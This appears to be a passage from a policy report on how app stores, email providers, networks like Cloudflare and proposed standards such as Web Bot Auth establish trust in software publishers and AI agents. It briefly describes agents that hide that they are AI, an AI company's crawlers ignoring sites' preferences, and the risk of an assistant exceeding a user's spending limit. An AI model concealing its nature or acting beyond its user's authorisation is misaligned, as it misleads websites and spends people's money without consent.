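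Outsiders can monitor web certificates through public logs and by scanning the internet. But Kozák and colleagues point out that code signing has no official list of legitimate publishers and that nobody can find compromised code-signing certificates by scanning. Researchers usually discover an abused certificate only after finding the malware it signed.

Requiring signatures also breaks old programs whose developers are no longer around to sign them, such as a program from 2008 whose developer has vanished. Browser makers could reduce similar breakage over time because a web host can add certificates to thousands of neglected sites. Microsoft has the leverage to impose a strict rule, since it controls all access to Windows, but it has been cautious because its customers depend on a huge number of old programs, many of which would stop working. Apple could go further because it issues every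 Developer ID itself and had fewer old business programs to keep running.

### Reputation and trial periods for AI agents

A railway that sells tickets to AI agents could follow SmartScreen's approach by giving a new operator low spending limits until it had a record of honest purchases. This would catch some bad operators that had passed an identity check. It would also hold back small newcomers, as SmartScreen does, and make established identities worth stealing or buying.

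An equivalent of notarization for agents would be harder to build. Apple scans the same file that the user will run, but an agent's actions depend on instructions and web pages that it reads after any inspection. A scan could find known malware in the agent's software but could not show that the agent would stay within Dana's $100 limit.

Microsoft's trial period for drivers may be the most useful idea to copy. The railway could record which purchases a proof requirement would have blocked on each account, and enforce the requirement only on accounts where it would have blocked none for several months. A company whose travel software always supplies proof would then be protected if someone stole its login. Dana's account would never qualify while she also bought tickets by hand, so the railway would have to protect her another way, such as with a spending cap that applies to every purchase.

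## How app stores set rules for developers

Windows and macOS let a determined user run a program that has failed their checks, but a phone maker can refuse an app altogether. In most countries, iPhone owners can get apps only through Apple's App Store, so Apple's rules for developers work like licence conditions. In the adopter's condition, s is close to 100% for iPhone users, and P is everything a developer earns from them. Android phones also accept apps from websites and other stores (sideloading), so Google's store rules used to bind only developers who wanted to be in Google Play.

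A store with this much power still has to consider breakage, because its own customers lose any app that it throws out.

### Apple's postponed encryption deadline

Apple introduced App Transport Security with iOS 9 in September 2015. It blocks unencrypted connections from apps built for that version or later. Developers could exempt particular domains in a settings file that ships with the app, or turn off the protection for all domains with a single entry. In June 2016 Apple announced that App Store apps would have to use the feature by the end of the year, and developers would need to justify broad exemptions to its reviewers.

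That December the security firm Appthority examined 200 iPhone apps common in companies and found the general exemption in 83% of them. On 21 December Apple postponed the deadline to give developers more time, without setting a new date. In 2019 another firm, Wandera, found the protection switched off in about two thirds of 30,000 apps. Such an app may still encrypt everything it sends, but the phone no longer requires it to.

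Apple's threat was aimed at developers, but many could not have complied by themselves because other companies had to add the encryption. An app with advertising loads pictures and scripts from servers that belong to ad networks and their clients, and an ad on an unencrypted server would not appear. In August 2015, Google's advertising team had published instructions for switching the protection off so that its ads would keep loading.

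### Google Play's minimum target version

Google got further by raising the Android version that apps had to target. Every Android app declares a target, the version its developer built it for. Newer phones apply the older rules to apps with an old target, which keeps old apps working but also lets developers avoid new protections. For example, apps that target Android 6, released in 2015, or later must ask during use for access to the camera, contacts or location, and the user can refuse. An app that targeted Android 5 still got all the permissions it listed when it was installed, even on a new phone.

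In December 2017 Google announced that new apps on Google Play would have to target Android 8 or later from August 2018, and updates to existing apps from that November. It has raised this minimum regularly since. Google said that over 150,000 apps added support for the newer permissions during 2018, and that outside Google Play, where the rule had no effect, more than 95% of the spyware it detected targeted Android versions from before those permissions. In 2023 Android 14 began blocking apps that target versions below Android 6, whatever their source, although a user can still install one from a computer with developer tools.

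Google Play's version rule also spread encryption. Android 9 blocks unencrypted connections by default in apps that target it, and from November 2019 app updates in Google Play had to target it. In December 2019, Google reported that 80% of Android apps encrypted their traffic by default, as did 90% of those that targeted Android 9 or later. This result is not directly comparable with Wandera's, because Wandera looked at a different set of apps and Google started later, when more servers supported HTTPS. Still, developers can plan for an annual deadline, and Google could begin with new apps, which have no existing users to lose.

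Most of the burden falls on abandoned apps. At first, Google left an app alone if its developer never updated it. In 2022 it announced that it would hide apps built for very old versions of Android from new users on newer phones. People who had already installed such an app could still reinstall it.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's App Tracking Transparency went against the financial interests of many developers. It took effect with iOS 14.5 on 26 April 2021, after Apple delayed it by several months. Before an app links a user's data with data from other companies' apps or websites for advertising, it must show a system window with the choices "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, iOS gives the app a string of zeros instead of the iPhone's advertising identifier, a number that lets different companies recognise the same phone.

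Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that about 4% of people in the United States agreed. A year later AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported about 46% worldwide among people who saw a request. Even by the higher estimate, most people refused. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year.

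Apps continued to track users by other means. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. The apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still collected enough details about a phone to tell it apart from others, a method called fingerprinting. The study found nine apps that used fingerprinting to derive a shared identifier for the user. Apple's rules forbid this, but iOS can withhold only the identifier it controls. Reviewers have to find other forms of tracking, and they cannot see what happens on a developer's server.

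The prompt may nonetheless have protected people. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) compared US zip codes with different shares of iPhone users. They estimated that after the change, a 10% higher share was associated with about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud.

### Verified developers on Android

In August 2025 Google announced that it would extend Google Play's identity check to the rest of Android. Under the plan in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025), every app on a certified device would need a verified developer, wherever the app came from. Certified devices are those that ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, puts them at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, as cited in *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The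 Hacker News, 2026).

Suppose Mira makes a phone version of her photo organiser and offers it on her website. She opens an account with Google, pays a $25 fee and uploads government identification. She then registers the app's package name, a unique identifier such as org.example.photos, and proves that she holds the key used to sign the app. When someone installs it, a Google service on the phone checks whether the app is registered. If it isn't, the normal installation fails.

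Frey compares this to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Google confirms who Mira is but does not review her app. The aim is to stop people whose malware Google has removed from returning immediately under another name. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan, so this private rule had some official support in the first countries to be covered.

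Google's evidence is a comparison of malware rates. Frey reported over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than from Google Play, and in March 2026 Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reported over 90 times more. These ratios are good evidence that sideloading is riskier, but they do not show how much of the malware comes from repeat offenders whom an identity check would stop. Some criminals may also get past the check, since they have often obtained Windows certificates in stolen or invented names.

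The plan changed most in March 2026, when Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, described an "advanced flow" for people who want unregistered apps:

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. They confirm that nobody is coaching them.
3. They restart the phone and unlock it again, which cuts off a caller or anyone watching the screen remotely.
4. They wait a day and confirm the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
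5. They allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each installation still brings up a warning.

Google designed the wait to defeat fraudsters who stay on the phone and hurry their victims. Each user goes through it only once, and apps installed with ADB, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer, don't require it (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In a poll by Android Authority, the website that published that article, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are not typical phone users, but Google built the exception for them.

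The table compares the original plan with the position that Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reported in November.

| | Plan in August 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, from September 2026 | All apps on certified devices | Apps from seven participating stores |
| Unregistered apps | Not installable | Installable through the advanced flow or ADB |
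| Students and hobbyists | A separate account, details to follow | A free account without government ID, for up to 50 devices |
| Other countries | 2027 and beyond | From January 2027, starting with the seven stores |

The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026. The seven stores are Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google will extend the requirement to every source of apps over several months in 2027.

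So far the rule has had little chance to do good or harm. It applies to large stores but not to downloads from websites, which can also spread malware. Pogorelec reports that registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide. As with Chrome's count of page loads, the rest could include thousands of little-used apps.

### What F-Droid and others object to

F-Droid compiles open-source apps from their published code and often signs them with its own key. In September 2025 it said it could not require the apps' developers to register with Google. It said it also could not register the apps itself, because whoever registers a package name gains the exclusive right to distribute the app under that name. F-Droid warned that Google's registration rule would end the project and leave its users unable to install or update their apps.

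Google has since partly addressed this objection. In June 2026 it announced tools that let other stores register apps on a developer's behalf, and it later published a guide for open-source stores. But developers who will not identify themselves to Google still cannot register apps for general distribution. F-Droid made its prediction before Google described the advanced flow, and the rule has not yet taken effect for F-Droid's users. Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that the store was preparing its biggest update in a decade.

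F-Droid also argues that the rule is unnecessary because Google's Play Protect service already scans certified phones and disables known malware from any source. But Play Protect can act only after Google has recognised an app as harmful. An identity check could slow down a developer who tries again after being caught, if getting a new identity is harder than making a new app.

By 26 February 2026, 41 organisations had signed an open letter against the rule (published in full by Nextcloud, a maker of open-source software, 2026). They point out that Google cannot register developers in some countries under sanctions, and that one company would gain the power to disable any app across Android. EFF gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance, and who would have to trust Google not to pass their name to a government. Google's concessions do little for this developer.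 A free account would limit the app to 50 devices, and if the app stayed unregistered, users who needed it urgently would have to wait a day to install it.

EFF expects that if a company builds a way to block apps, governments will use it. It cites ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, which Apple removed in 2025 at least partly because of government threats. This objection would apply even if Google's only motive were safety.

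The opposition campaign Keep Android Open overstates its case when it warns that every unregistered app will be blocked on every device, with no opt-out. The advanced flow lets users opt out, though slowly, and phones without Google's services are unaffected. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a more measured view from LineageOS, an Android version that ships without those services. The project considers the fraud a real problem and the extra control over developers a convenient side effect, but does not claim to know Google's reasons.

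The open letter also criticizes Google's existing app reviews as opaque and inconsistent, with few ways to appeal. Published figures don't show whether reviewers treat similar apps alike. Apple's transparency report for 2022 lists 18,412 appeals against removals and 616 restored apps, about 3% of the number of appeals. That low rate could mean that Apple's first decisions were nearly always right or that appeals achieve very little. Many store rules depend on a reviewer's interpretation, whereas a browser applies the same automatic test to every site's certificate.

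### The rulings on Apple's tracking prompt

A store owner that also sells apps and advertising has a conflict of interest, because its safety rules can hurt its competitors. Apple, for example, defines tracking as combining data from different companies. It can therefore combine data from its own services without showing the tracking permission prompt, while a small publisher that relies on outside ad networks has to show it.

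Advertising and publishing associations complained about the prompt to France's competition authority, which refused to suspend it in March 2021. On 31 March 2025, the authority fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023. It found the way Apple had implemented the prompt neither necessary nor proportionate, though it did not object to the aim of protecting privacy.

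The main problem was that publishers had to ask for consent twice. European privacy law already required a French news app to ask its readers before tracking them. Apple's window did not meet the legal requirements, so the publisher had to show a second one. Readers had to agree twice to be tracked but could refuse just once. If 60% of readers agreed to each window independently, only 36% would agree to both. Apple's own apps at first did not ask for consent to personalised advertising, and from iOS 15 they asked once. The authority noted that small publishers suffered most because they depend on other companies' data. It also relied on advice from CNIL, the privacy regulator, that small changes to Apple's window would have let it meet the legal requirements too.

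Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It held that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally, and that developers could have given users the same protection by asking for consent in a single step.

Apple replied that its prompt gives people a clear choice about tracking and is the same for all developers, including Apple. That description of the prompt is accurate, but it does not address the objection about who has to show it. Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision, and had warned two months earlier that pressure in Europe might force it to withdraw the feature there. It also noted that the French authority had not ordered any specific change. Both authorities accepted that a private company may restrict tracking, so the rulings leave room for such rules if they burden competitors no more than the purpose requires.

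### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets obligations in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". Under the DMA, Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. Apple still requires apps from those stores to pass its own check, which it calls notarization, as on the Mac. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that the European Commission is examining that process.

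On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million. According to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results. The other €430 million was for stopping Google Play developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and for charging them too much when they did. Neither fine concerned developer verification.

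Google answered the second charge by citing safety. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the company would have to "dismantle safety protections on Google Play". Google added that the Commission's demands create a loophole around its app reviews (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). A link to an outside payment page can lead to fraud, but that risk does not explain the size or duration of Google's fees, which were part of the Commission's complaint.

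The DMA allows gatekeepers that open up operating system features to take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the system's integrity, provided they justify them. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission read this exception narrowly. It held that a gatekeeper cannot exclude others merely because it does not trust them, since nobody outside the company can verify that judgement.

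### Store rules for AI

In November 2025 Apple changed its review guidelines to name AI services. An app must tell people clearly where it will share their personal data, including with third-party AI, and get their explicit permission first. For example, a diary app must ask before it sends entries to an outside chatbot for a summary. This rule is harder to enforce than the limit on advertising identifiers, which the phone can withhold. If the diary app sends entries to its developer's own server, the phone cannot detect whether that server passes them on to an AI company.

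A European Commission decision of 16 July 2026 deals directly with AI agents. Under the decision, described in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini has, so that they can, for instance, book a taxi in another app. Users should see the changes from July 2027.

For five of these features, Google may first require an assistant to pass certification. One is screen automation, which lets an assistant operate other apps as a person would. According to Wolters Kluwer, the criteria must be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory, and may include protection against the main risks of AI agents. Google or an authority it creates certifies the assistants. Google can suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users, and it chooses the body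 that hears appeals.

Wolters Kluwer objects that this gives Google the kind of discretion the Commission denied Apple, and suggests that the Commission may consider AI agents riskier than the connected devices at issue in Apple's case. Some extra caution seems justified, because an assistant that can operate any app can also spend money in it. But nobody can check whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against attack the way a browser checks a signature. A developer whose assistant Google rejects may struggle to prove that Gemini would have failed the same test.

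Suppose Dana uses a certified rival assistant to buy her train ticket in the railway's Android app. Certification would give her some assurance about the assistant, and Google could cut it off everywhere if it began to defraud people. But the railway could not learn her $100 limit from the certification. Unlike the web, Android can distinguish the assistant's taps from Dana's, because it gives the assistant control of the screen, and it could pass this information to the railway's app. The railway could then demand proof of permission from the assistant but not from people who buy their own tickets.

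## How websites could recognise AI agents by signed requests

Android can distinguish an assistant's taps from the user's, but a website receives only requests. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator would sign each request, and the website could check which domain the signature belongs to. The closest precedent is in email, where Google and Yahoo began requiring large automated senders to prove their identity in 2024.

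### The bulk email rules of 2024

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three checks make this harder, all using records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain. DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the receiving provider checks against a public key in the DNS. DMARC requires the domain that passes one of these checks to match the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner say what providers should do with mail that fails. All three had existed for more than a decade by 2024, but many senders had not set them up.

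Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that Google would require authentication from February 2024 for bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders would also have to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints low. Yahoo enforced an identical policy, according to MediaPost.

Ordinary people fall below the threshold, and companies cannot easily avoid it. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google counts messages from all of a domain's subdomains together and permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender once it reaches the threshold.

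Google enforced the rules in stages. At first it returned temporary errors for a small portion of the failing messages, with a code identifying the missing requirement. Mail servers normally retry after such an error, so senders learned about the fault while their mail was only delayed. In April 2024 Google began rejecting some of the failing mail, but it postponed enforcing the DMARC and one-click unsubscribe requirements until June at the earliest. It tightened enforcement again in November 2025.

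Valimail, which sells email authentication, relays Google's results in its blog post *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. If both figures describe the same comparison, about 143 billion such messages still arrived. Valimail also counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024.

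This is stronger evidence for the enforcer's influence than the rise of HTTPS, because the authentication methods were already old and the change followed a rule with a set start date. The figures don't separate senders who added authentication from those who stopped sending, and they don't measure fraud. Spammers can authenticate their own domains, so Google also judges senders' conduct. It tells bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of messages and never let them reach 0.3%.

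Microsoft followed with a similar rule for its Outlook.com addresses. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced the rule on 2 April 2025, and it took effect on 5 May for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes a first stage in which mail that fails the requirements goes to the junk folder, but according to *What are the Microsoft Outlook sender requirements?*, Microsoft dropped that stage before enforcement began. Microsoft gave senders 33 days to comply, compared with Google's four months, but most of them had already had to meet Google's requirements.

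Some legitimate mail failed the checks. When a company forwards a customer's message, the message arrives from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list, and any change along the way can invalidate the DKIM signature. One reader commented on Microsoft's announcement to complain that a growing number of companies could no longer reach customers at Outlook addresses. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the rule that the domains must match.

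### Names, addresses and robots.txt

Websites today rely on signs of identity about as weak as the old "From" line in email. A bot usually names itself in its user-agent text, a line in each request that describes the software. Any program can copy another's line, and an agent that drives a real browser has a reason to use Chrome's, because some pages display properly only in browsers they support.

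Network addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent the same address to one customer after another, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. It could also use passwords, but it would need a separate arrangement with every website its agents might visit.

A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that its owner asks particular crawlers to avoid. It works only if a crawler gives its real name and chooses to comply.

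*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, shows how little websites can learn from a visitor's user-agent text and IP address. For 21 of the agents, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Six used Chrome-like user-agent text and connected from home or local IP addresses, as a human visitor would. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

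### How Web Bot Auth works

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, now has a working group for it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

Suppose that Dana's assistant runs on its operator's servers and looks up train fares. The process goes as follows:

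1. The operator generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed place on its domain, assistant.example.
3. For each request, the assistant's software signs selected parts with the private key. It adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They hold the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the key directory.
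4. The railway's server fetches the directory over HTTPS, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The server picks out the right key, checks the signature against the request as it arrived, and checks that the signature has not expired.
6. The railway decides what to do with requests from assistant.example. It can allow them, limit their number, block them or simply log them.

The fourth step depends on the domain's HTTPS certificate, which stops an impostor from serving a false directory. The certificate is the only thing an operator needs from anyone else, and free ones are available.

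Here is a request of this kind, with the key's fingerprint and the signature shortened and one long header split over several lines:

```
GET /fares/boston/2026-12-11 HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796385600;expires=1796385660;
    keyid="Vq3d...x8M";tag="web-bot-auth"
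Signature: sig1=:m9Kz...Qw==:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET and Host lines | The assistant asks railway.example for Friday's fares to Boston |
| Signature-Agent | The key directory is at assistant.example |
| "@method" "@authority" "@path" | The signature covers the type of request, the site and the page |
| "signature-agent";key="sig1" | It also covers the Signature-Agent line, so nobody can swap in another domain |
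| created and expires | The signature is valid for 60 seconds from noon UTC on 4 December 2026 |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key that the railway should use |
| tag | The signature is for Web Bot Auth and no other purpose |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The signature on this request covers more than the draft requires. The draft lets an operator sign only the site's name and the Signature-Agent line, but that signature is then valid for any request to the same site until it expires. Someone who obtained a copy, for example from a badly protected log, could attach it to a different request.

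By default, the signature does not cover the body of a request, which is where web forms usually put the details of an order. If the assistant orders a $94 seat, the same signature would also be valid for an order for the $600 one. To prevent this, the assistant's software has to add a hash of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages.

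The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare does not check whether it has seen a signature before. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Each website keeps accepting signatures made with the stolen key until its copy of the directory expires, which could take a day or more.

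The draft requires servers to accept a key only for the address that published it. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key at evil.example and later sign a request that names assistant.example as its source. A server that searched all the keys it had ever seen would find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to assistant.example.

### What a valid signature leaves open

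A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from assistant.example's directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. If the railway already knows which company owns the domain, it can in practice use the signature to answer the first of its four questions. As with web certificates, an operator with a bad record can start again under another domain.

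The signature may also belong to a supplier rather than the company in charge of the agent, because many agents use cloud browsers that other companies run. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans separate keys for each customer, according to Rijo. The draft lets both the agent's operator and the cloud browser sign the same request, but two valid signatures do not show that the operator authorized the browser to act on its behalf.

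A signature does not show that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can send requests under an agent's authenticated identity. A railway that relaxed its limits for AI assistants could therefore help ticket touts who use such scripts.

The second question, whom the agent acts for, is outside the working group's scope. In November 2026, Cloudflare proposed to take it up in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, which argues that websites should be able to serve users and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition that will take its work on delegation to standards bodies, but did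 not name the members.

A hashed ID would let the railway recognise Dana's account from one visit to the next. It would not include her $100 limit, so answering the third and fourth questions would still require a separate record of what she had allowed.

### A standard behind schedule

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page gives the working group's charter, which the IETF approved on 23 October 2025. The charter had three milestones, each requiring the group to send documents to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards.

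| Document | Due | Position at the start of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method of authenticating bots | 30 April 2026 | Adopted as a group draft on 1 September, not yet sent |
| Way to convey further information about bots | 30 April 2026 | No group document |
| Advice on operating the system | 31 August 2026 | No group document |

The group had therefore missed all three dates. Work on the second document had begun outside the group's formal list, in IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft that describes a standard way for operators to publish details about their agents.

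Companies began using signatures before there was a standard. Cloudflare began accepting them for its verified bots in July 2025, more than a year before the group adopted a draft. Some operators still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header, so websites may have to support two versions. The delay has not slowed adoption much so far, but early users, especially Cloudflare, have had to settle many practical questions themselves.

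### Who signs and who checks

By September 2026, Google had joined OpenAI and Amazon in signing agents' requests. Google calls its version experimental and signs only some requests. It advises websites to keep checking network addresses and to treat signatures as extra evidence.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, so its customers don't need their own software to do it. Rijo lists other companies that have added support, including the website host Vercel, the online shop host Shopify and the log-in provider Stytch. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same signatures. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and browser makers are backing PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents.

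Operators benefit from signing their agents' requests if signing gets the agents past filters that would otherwise stop them. A 2025 presentation to the IETF about reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service, called agents "guilty by association" because such services link automation with abuse. It argued that users, agent companies and websites all want legitimate agents to get through. Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for AI companies, compares a signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many places accept it.

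Signing can also hurt an operator, because a website can block a declared agent more easily than one that looks like a person. Cloudflare always gives its own signed remote browser a bot score of 1, which marks its traffic as automated. Customers that block all low-scoring traffic would block this browser too, unless they made an exception. The benefit b in the adopter's condition can therefore be negative on sites that don't want agents.

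### From rewarding signatures to requiring them

So far, the incentive to sign requests resembles the early rewards for HTTPS. Signing may improve an agent's access, but an agent that doesn't sign faces no fixed penalty. A website can't refuse all unsigned requests without also blocking people, whose browsers don't sign theirs. The draft lets a website refuse a request and ask the sender to try again with a signature, but this helps only when the site has some other reason to suspect a bot.

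Gmail's threshold suggests a narrower rule. A railway could demand signatures only from network addresses that send more than, say, 1,000 requests an hour. This would cover a cloud service that runs assistants for thousands of customers without affecting a family at home. Offices and mobile networks, where many people share an address, would need exemptions.

A company that filters traffic for many websites could enforce such a rule better than the railway could, because it can count an operator's requests across all of them. If an operator sent five requests to each of 1,000 sites, the traffic would look harmless to each site, but the company would count 5,000 requests.

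A volume rule would miss an assistant that runs in Dana's own browser and makes a few dozen requests from her home, as well as operators that spread their traffic over many home connections. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that voluntary signing is ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves, and studies how websites might recognise agents by their technical and behavioural traits. Without such detection, a signing requirement would mainly affect operators that already cooperate.

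### Cloudflare's directory and its default blocks

Cloudflare has done the most to attach consequences to identity. Lee's *The age of agents* announced the company's signed-agent programme in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must generally act for end users rather than a single company, its requests must carry valid signatures, and it must follow Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. The first agents to join were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

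Cloudflare lists accepted agents in a public directory with their traffic patterns. The directory is stricter than the standard requires, since anyone can publish a key but Cloudflare decides which agents to list. Cloudflare planned to let its large customers allow or block all signed agents with a single rule.

In 2025 Cloudflare also began blocking AI crawlers by default, as Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray* mentions. The default applied to sites that newly joined its network, and their owners could switch it off. This resembles the browsers' default distrust, because Cloudflare blocks the crawlers even if the owner never opens the settings.

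That policy covered software that collects pages for AI companies, whereas Dana's assistant visits a site for one customer. In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced the single block with separate choices for search, agents and AI training (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). A railway can now refuse crawlers that gather training data and still let assistants buy tickets. Two months later Cloudflare introduced an "Accountable" label, in a scheme with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that sites could refuse AI training and stay visible in search results (*Have it both ways*, 2026).

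A place in the directory also depends on conduct. In 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its verified bots, saying that its crawlers had not respected sites' preferences. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces regular checks, on the ground that identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour. Bots that ignore robots.txt or requests to slow down will drop to a lower trust band. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (2026), each customer will choose the lowest band it accepts, but Cloudflare has not set a start date.

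These checks resemble Google's limit on spam complaints and address a weakness that certificates never fixed. They suit crawlers better than agents, because a network can detect whether a bot fetched a forbidden page but not whether an assistant bought a ticket its user never wanted.

### Who decides which agents get in

If a few networks filter much of the web's traffic, an operator they reject may have nowhere useful to send its agents. Agent Community, a site for people who build agents, says Cloudflare's programme is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers but amounts to gatekeeping for the wider web. It objects that operators must apply, satisfy a policy and generate enough traffic, and that Cloudflare drops bots that become inactive.

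One version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare finds bots in a sample of its traffic. A volunteer whose agent makes 50 requests a day could not have qualified, however well the agent behaved. Gmail's threshold exempts small senders from the demand for proof, whereas a volume threshold for admission keeps small operators out of the group that websites are most likely to trust.

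Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that operators don't have to ask Cloudflare for an identity. Operators publish their own keys, the draft requires no prior relationship between a bot and a website, and any website can check signatures itself. Other organisations can publish competing lists of agents. Under the draft, a list may name only the operators' key directories, and each website then fetches the keys directly from those directories.

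This prevents one company from controlling who has an identity, but not from deciding which agents are admitted. DKIM keys are also self-published under an open standard, yet Google, Yahoo and Microsoft decide which bulk mail reaches a large share of inboxes. A valid HTTPS certificate was enough to remove Chrome's "Not secure" label, whereas an agent's valid signature only gives the network a reliable identity to use when deciding whether to admit it.

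Site owners have more say over Cloudflare than mail senders have over Gmail, because they are its customers and can override its defaults or move to another network. An owner who loses sales to a block has a reason to do either. But many small sites will probably keep the default, and an agent's operator is not the customer and can only apply to Cloudflare.

Cloudflare also has potentially conflicting interests. It helps to write the standard, runs a remote browser that signs requests, keeps the directory, and tests a system that charges crawlers for access. If networks published their reasons for rejecting agents, outsiders could check for bias by comparing several networks' decisions, as with Google's double role in web certificates.

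The working group has acknowledged the problem but has not settled it. An early *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter tells the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the web's openness. It assigns the second task to the document on operations, which was due in August 2026 but had not been adopted by the group by then.

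Small operators also give up more privacy. The operator of Dana's assistant signs requests for all its customers with the same key, so the signature alone does not single her out. A hobbyist who runs an agent under a personal domain would show the same name to every website the agent visits, and those sites could combine their records. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a role or a company rather than a person, but this is little help to someone whose agent has only one user.

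## Which websites refuse AI agents, and what US law allows

A signature helps an agent only on websites that admit agents. In the autumn of 2026, Amazon, United Airlines and several of the largest US banks turned away most outside agents. Shortly before, a federal appeals court had ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win an anti-hacking claim against the maker of an agent that runs in the customer's own browser. Companies can still block such agents or ban them by contract, but they have to recognise the agents first.

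### Who refused, and on what grounds

The table shows the refusals with the strongest reporting. The Amazon entry draws on TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and the bank entries draw on Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The United entry draws on CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) and Cross's *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (2026).

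| Company | What it refuses | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, September | Purchases by Muse, Meta's new personal assistant, which now meets a pop-up saying that it is not authorized | Security, privacy, and Muse's failure to identify itself |
| JPMorgan Chase, October | "Just any outside agent" | Too risky for clients and for the bank |
| Charles Schwab, October | Unauthorized agents | Control over authentication and the customer's experience |
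| Morgan Stanley, October | All third-party agents | None reported |
| United Airlines, 11 November | Unauthorized agents that book, change or service tickets | Security, and federal rules on check-in |

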